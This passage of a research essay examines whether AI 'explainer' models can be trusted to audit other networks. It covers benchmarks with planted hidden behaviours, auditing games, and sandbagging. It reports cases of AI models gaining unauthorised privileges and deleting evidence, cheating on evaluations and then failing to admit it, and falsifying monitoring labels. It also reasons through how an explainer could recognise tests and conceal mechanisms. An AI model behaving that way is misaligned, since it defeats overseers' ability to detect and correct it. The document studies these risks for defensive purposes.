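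The evidence is too weak to establish Mehta's conclusion that the models noticed the hints and chose not to report them. The 20.7% reporting rate covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had little reason to mention it. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could look back and find the hint. Instructing models to report any hint before answering raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. A specific question therefore gets more information from a network than a general request for an explanation, but it also produces many false alarms, and a judge who doesn't know what the dangerous mechanism is can't ask a very specific question.

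### Training a network to report on itself

Training can make a network put more of its internal information into words. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on facts that it could not reliably state when asked, such as the native language of an essay's writer. They gave the model either the text or an explainer's descriptions of the model's activations as it read the text. The model answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The explainer had started as a copy of the model, so here the shared weights helped to recover something that the model would not have reported.

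The same closeness has helped in audits of a company's own models. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then deleted the evidence. The explainer described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. An explainer that shared the model's aims and understood its task could have left this out. The case suggests that present explainers of this type do not always hide misbehaviour by the network they come from, though auditors can't count the cases that an explainer concealed.

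Descriptions of activations seem less useful for predicting what a network would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several such methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would respond to such a change, which would also make it hard to predict the effect of a trigger.

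Another approach is to train a network to describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a small set of additional weights that makes any variant describe its own behaviour. They then attached these weights to models with unfamiliar behaviours. One model had 52 known habits that all served a hidden goal of exploiting the system that scored its answers. With the added weights, it reported 16 of the habits, up from two, but never stated the goal. Models trained to comply with harmful requests in code reported that they complied but did not mention the code that triggered this behaviour.

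One experiment measures the effect of a shared base model. Variants reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when they acquired it after the additional weights had been trained, but in only 8% to 10% when the base model already had it during that training. An explainer trained this way is therefore worse at reporting what every model in the family has in common, including any dangerous mechanism from the original training. It also often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have.

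Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, extended the method to unplanned side effects. They collected 213 adapted models from a public website, measured how each responded to 1,523 harmful requests, and trained an explainer to describe whether that model had become safer or riskier than its base model. The explainer also worked on new models and new types of harm. But the training examples contain only changes that the tests detected, and they describe each model relative to its base, so a danger already in the base model would count as no change.

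### Weaker and independent explainers

The obvious remedy is to use an explainer with as little connection to the network as possible. It should have a different base model, training data and rewards, and should not have been trained on the network's own text. An older or smaller model might also be less able to deceive the judge. But such an explainer lacks the privileged access that Mayne and colleagues measured, and it may not understand the network well enough to notice a dangerous mechanism.

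The formula for two explainers shows how much weakness the judge can accept. If they miss the mechanism with different probabilities, p₁ and p₂, it becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a strong explainer misses 10% of dangerous mechanisms. Adding a second explainer that also misses 10%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, leaves 6.4% undetected. Adding a weak explainer that misses 40%, with a correlation of only 0.1, leaves 5.5%, so the weak explainer is the better choice. If the weak explainer misses 70%, adding it leaves 8.4%, and the judge would do better with the second strong one.

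Evidence from panels of LLM judges supports some use of weaker models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds that 32 judges provide only about two independent votes on questions with a right answer. Replacing some of the six best judges with models ranked 15th to 32nd made the panel more accurate and more diverse, because the best judges had largely duplicated each other.

Goel and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The weaker models had evidently learned some things that the stronger ones hadn't, even though they had learned less overall.

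Measuring how much two models differ is better than assuming they differ because they come from different companies. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models by measuring their similarity. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. The program saves more space when the answers have more patterns in common.

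They then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of exam questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. A measure based on the meaning of the answers showed almost no difference between the two groups. The compression test therefore helps a judge choose explainers whose mistakes overlap less, but even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance.

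When an explainer may share the aims of the network it explains, a weak explainer has an advantage that error rates don't measure. If it can't work out which mechanisms would serve a hidden goal, it can't selectively omit them. A plain search has no aims to share. But an explainer that is too weak to recognise a mechanism will omit it by mistake, and the judge will see the same clean report as if the omission were deliberate.

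A closely related explainer can propose what the network might be doing, and an independent one can test each proposal. The independent explainer then needs less ability, because testing a stated mechanism is usually easier than finding it. This works well for mechanisms that the related explainer reports. If it conceals a mechanism, the judge depends entirely on the independent explainer to find it unaided. The judge can estimate how often the independent explainer would succeed only by testing it on networks whose hidden mechanisms are already known.

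## Testing the explainer on networks whose mechanism is known

A tester can measure how often an explainer finds hidden mechanisms by training known ones into networks. The tester gives the explainer these networks without revealing the mechanisms, then compares its reports with what was trained in. This also tests what the explainer chooses to examine and what it leaves out, which checking a single explanation cannot do.

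### How to build a test

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 variants of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversations. Others need a trigger. One variant gives only positive feedback when talking to Anthropic's researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data.

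They built and used the test in five steps:

1. They installed each behaviour in two ways. Some variants learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
2. They ran 50 scenarios on each variant to confirm that it had picked up the behaviour.
3. They trained the variants not to confess. Many had admitted their behaviour when asked directly, which would have made the test too easy. One training method only showed the variants good evasive answers, while a second also penalised confessions and worked better.
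4. They gave each variant to an AI agent, which had to work out the hidden behaviour.
5. A language model compared the agent's answers with the planted behaviour.

What the results show depends on which mechanisms the tester plants. To learn whether an explainer would find a rare trigger, for example, the tester has to plant rare triggers. Planted mechanisms may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a dangerous mechanism that arises in ordinary training might be spread more widely. At the other extreme, a tester could plant one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier, which honest and dishonest explainers would both fail to find.

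The tester also needs clean networks, with nothing planted in them. Without these, an explainer could find every planted mechanism just by reporting a dangerous mechanism in every network. The clean networks should go through a similar amount of harmless extra training, so that the explainer can't pick out the networks with planted mechanisms just by noticing that they were altered.

The tests measure the explainer's miss rate, which is the share of planted mechanisms it fails to report, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean networks in which it reports one. Suppose both are 10%, and 50 of 1,000 real networks are dangerous. The explainer would raise 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. Of the 860 networks it cleared, five would be dangerous.

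### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, human researchers acted as the explainer in a similar test. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The language model first learned about these errors from invented documents, then learned to exploit some of the errors. Four teams had to find out what was wrong with the language model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it.

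Three of the teams could study the model's weights and its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not uncover the objective.

The result suggests that access matters a lot, although the evidence is weak because only one team lacked it. The training data also made the task easier than it might be in practice, because it included documents about the errors the model exploited. If a network developed a misaligned aim by accident, its training data would probably not include such documents.

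*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, that went worse for the investigators. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Underperformance may be harder to find than a bad habit because it looks like an ordinary lack of skill.

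### AI agents as auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and the agent also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, the agent used its tools to find signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

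AuditBench measures how often such an agent succeeds across many models. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now more than a year old. It investigated each variant 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the variant continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The continuations sometimes revealed material that the variant had learned to withhold as an assistant. Tools that read or changed the variant's activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest variants, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession.

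| Variants of Llama 3.3 70B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| All, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group (documents, weaker training against confession), average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group (conversations, stronger training against confession), average across tools | 22.2% |

On the hardest group of variants, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This group is probably the closest of the four to a network that hides a mechanism competently, though Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best matches future models.

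The agent often failed even when its tools had found the right evidence. One variant cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it could use it without the second model's help. A more capable agent might close much of this gap, but the failures would still look the same to a judge who saw only the final report.

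Running the agent again also helps less than the averages suggest, because it found some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. Five runs would find about 89% of the behaviours if every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a bias against AI regulation in just 1 of 16 runs on one variant. A tool that describes activations in words raised the latter to 14 of 16, so switching tools can help more than trying again with the same one.

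AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because every variant had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without losing credit. A judge who received ten guesses about a real network would not know which, if any, were correct.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic and included two harmless ones as controls. A person working with an automated agent, using the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither control. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so the test shows only that the audit can catch a model that makes little effort to hide.

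### What a perfect score still allows

Suppose an explainer finds all 30 of the mechanisms planted in 30 networks. If its successes are independent, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate m follows as it did for random test inputs, by setting (1 − m)^30 to 0.05:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Zero misses on 30 networks is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%. With one miss, the upper bound rises to about 15%.

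| Planted mechanisms, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The same formula bounds the false-alarm rate in tests on clean networks. Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models, but these results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. Five models are too few to show whether the audit is good.

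The sample size in this calculation is the number of different mechanisms, so repeated runs on the same network don't increase it. If the 30 networks contained only five different mechanisms, each planted in six networks, an explainer that found a mechanism in one network would probably find it in the others. The effective sample size would be closer to five than to 30, and the bound would be closer to 45%.

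The bound also covers only mechanisms like the planted ones. Strictly, it holds for a population from which the tester drew the 30 at random, and nobody can draw at random from the dangerous mechanisms that future training might produce. AuditBench shows that results can transfer badly between training methods. Its variants had the same list of 14 behaviours and differed only in training. The best tool missed about 13% of the behaviours on the easiest variants, while the average tool missed about 78% on the hardest. A tester can reduce this problem by using several training methods and reporting the miss rate for each, since an overall average could hide a method for which the explainer almost always fails.

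### When the explainer recognises the test

Results from even a large and varied test carry over to real use only if the explainer behaves the same way in both. A misaligned explainer that recognises a test has good reason to report honestly. It loses nothing by exposing a planted mechanism, because the tester already knows about it. Honest reports also earn the trust it would need later to convince the judge of a false account of a network it is protecting. The explainer could therefore have a perfect test record that gives no evidence of how it would report on such a network.

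Suppose the explainer can find all 30 planted mechanisms, recognises each test independently with probability r, and hides the mechanism whenever it believes the case is real. It would then report all 30 with probability r^30, which is about 0.1% if r is 0.80, 29% if r is 0.96 and 74% if r is 0.99. Thirty tests would therefore usually expose an explainer that recognises 96% of tests, but not one that recognises 99%.

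A misaligned explainer could pass these tests and still mislead testers about other networks, for two reasons. First, tests often share the same giveaways, so an explainer that recognises one may recognise them all. Second, an explainer that protects networks sharing its own goal has no reason to hide a harmless planted habit, such as flattery, even when it believes the case is real. To detect such an explainer, the tester would have to plant something it might want to protect, without knowing what that is.

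Current tests of auditing agents do little to hide that they are tests. In AuditBench, the agent's instructions are to identify the planted behaviour, and each variant plays PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but it measures the agent's ability, not its honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues also released their models and training data, so a later explainer could already know the answers from its own training, or look them up.

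### How often models notice evaluations

The available figures come from tests of models' own behaviour, not of their explanations of other networks, but they show how well current systems can recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

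A model that considers the possibility that it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. The 96% is also hard to interpret without the rate in real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere couldn't use that suspicion to tell tests from real use. In a study published by OpenAI and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models wrote that they were in a test, both in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. The models wrote this in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

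The models behaved 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The test measured whether they respected warnings, and when a model guessed this, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, which called for the opposite response, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models are a small sample and that the test cases match the real cases only approximately.

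A test can mislead even when the explainer has no plan to deceive. A reward-seeking explainer might report every fault it finds when it thinks the grader wants faults, then report fewer when it thinks a developer with a release date wants reassurance.

Recognising a test also seems to affect what models do in Anthropic's audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model then scored whether Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which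 direction, so readers can't correct for it.

The true rates may be higher. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* cites the company's 2026 risk report, which acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe. Reading a model's written reasoning won't settle whether it recognised a test. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model it had tested before. Recognising a test takes much less thought than solving such problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

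### Making tests and real cases look alike

To make tests more realistic, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also measures how easily a model can distinguish the company's audit transcripts from real use. But OpenAI warns that a new generation of models can recognize a setting as artificial even if the previous generation did not, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that a conversation is simulated, even when it is based on real ones.

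Testers of explainers have the advantage of not having to simulate a world. An explainer's real job is to examine a network and write a report, and a planted network, whose mechanism the tester already knows, can be just as real as any other. The tester can use the same instructions, tools and deadlines for planted and ordinary networks, and mix the planted ones into the explainer's ordinary work.

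Suppose the judge has 100 real networks to examine, five of them dangerous, and adds 15 with planted mechanisms. Then 15 of the 20 mechanisms to be found are planted. If the explainer can't tell which, each attempt to hide one has a 75% chance of showing up as a miss in the test. The explainer would have to be honest nearly all the time or look incompetent. This works only if the planted mechanisms closely resemble real ones and include some that the explainer would want to hide. The extra training that installs them may also leave traces, which is another reason to give the real networks' clean counterparts similar training.

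The judge can also compare an explainer's results on obvious tests and disguised ones. If the explainer finds 95% of mechanisms when it knows it is being tested, but 70% when the same kinds of mechanism appear in apparently routine work, something other than ability is affecting its reports. The explainer may be concealing mechanisms, or it may try harder when it expects to be graded. In both cases the judge should rely on the lower figure.

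### Explainers that mislead

The 2025 experiments mentioned earlier showed that language models can write deceptive explanations that still score well. Whether models mislead without being told to is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from models' reports about their own work.

In July 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online, and others probed the evaluation software. When AISI asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but it warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, such as in AI safety research. An explainer with internet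 access could likewise look up the answers if the set of planted mechanisms had been published.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* contains the case closest to a misleading explainer. In one of its four case studies, which cover models from several developers, a model falsified labels used to monitor AI systems. A misaligned explainer would also corrupt the evidence people use to oversee AI, but these labels did not describe a network's internal computation.

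None of these studies shows an explainer hiding a dangerous mechanism of its own accord. That is only mildly reassuring, because few tests have given an explainer a reason to hide anything.

### Whether people notice

Readers might not become suspicious of an explainer that misled them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed more than 200 people an AI's recommendations, each with an explanation. Some recommendations were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. Participants reported almost the same trust in these explanations as in honest explanations of correct answers. Most based their trust on the explanation itself rather than on the facts or their view of the AI system.

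Misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and authoritative evidence such as citations or statistics. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business, and less vulnerable in mathematics and law. Younger participants, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI highly were most easily misled.

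The participants were not specialists in neural networks, and an expert judge with good checks should do better. But reporting on a large network is an extremely hard task, and such reports naturally come in the style that participants found most convincing. Fan and colleagues also found that trust fell gradually when participants repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and that a run of honest ones restored it. An explainer that reports honestly in every test could build its judge's trust in the same way. One precaution is for someone else to run the checks and record the results before the judge reads the report.
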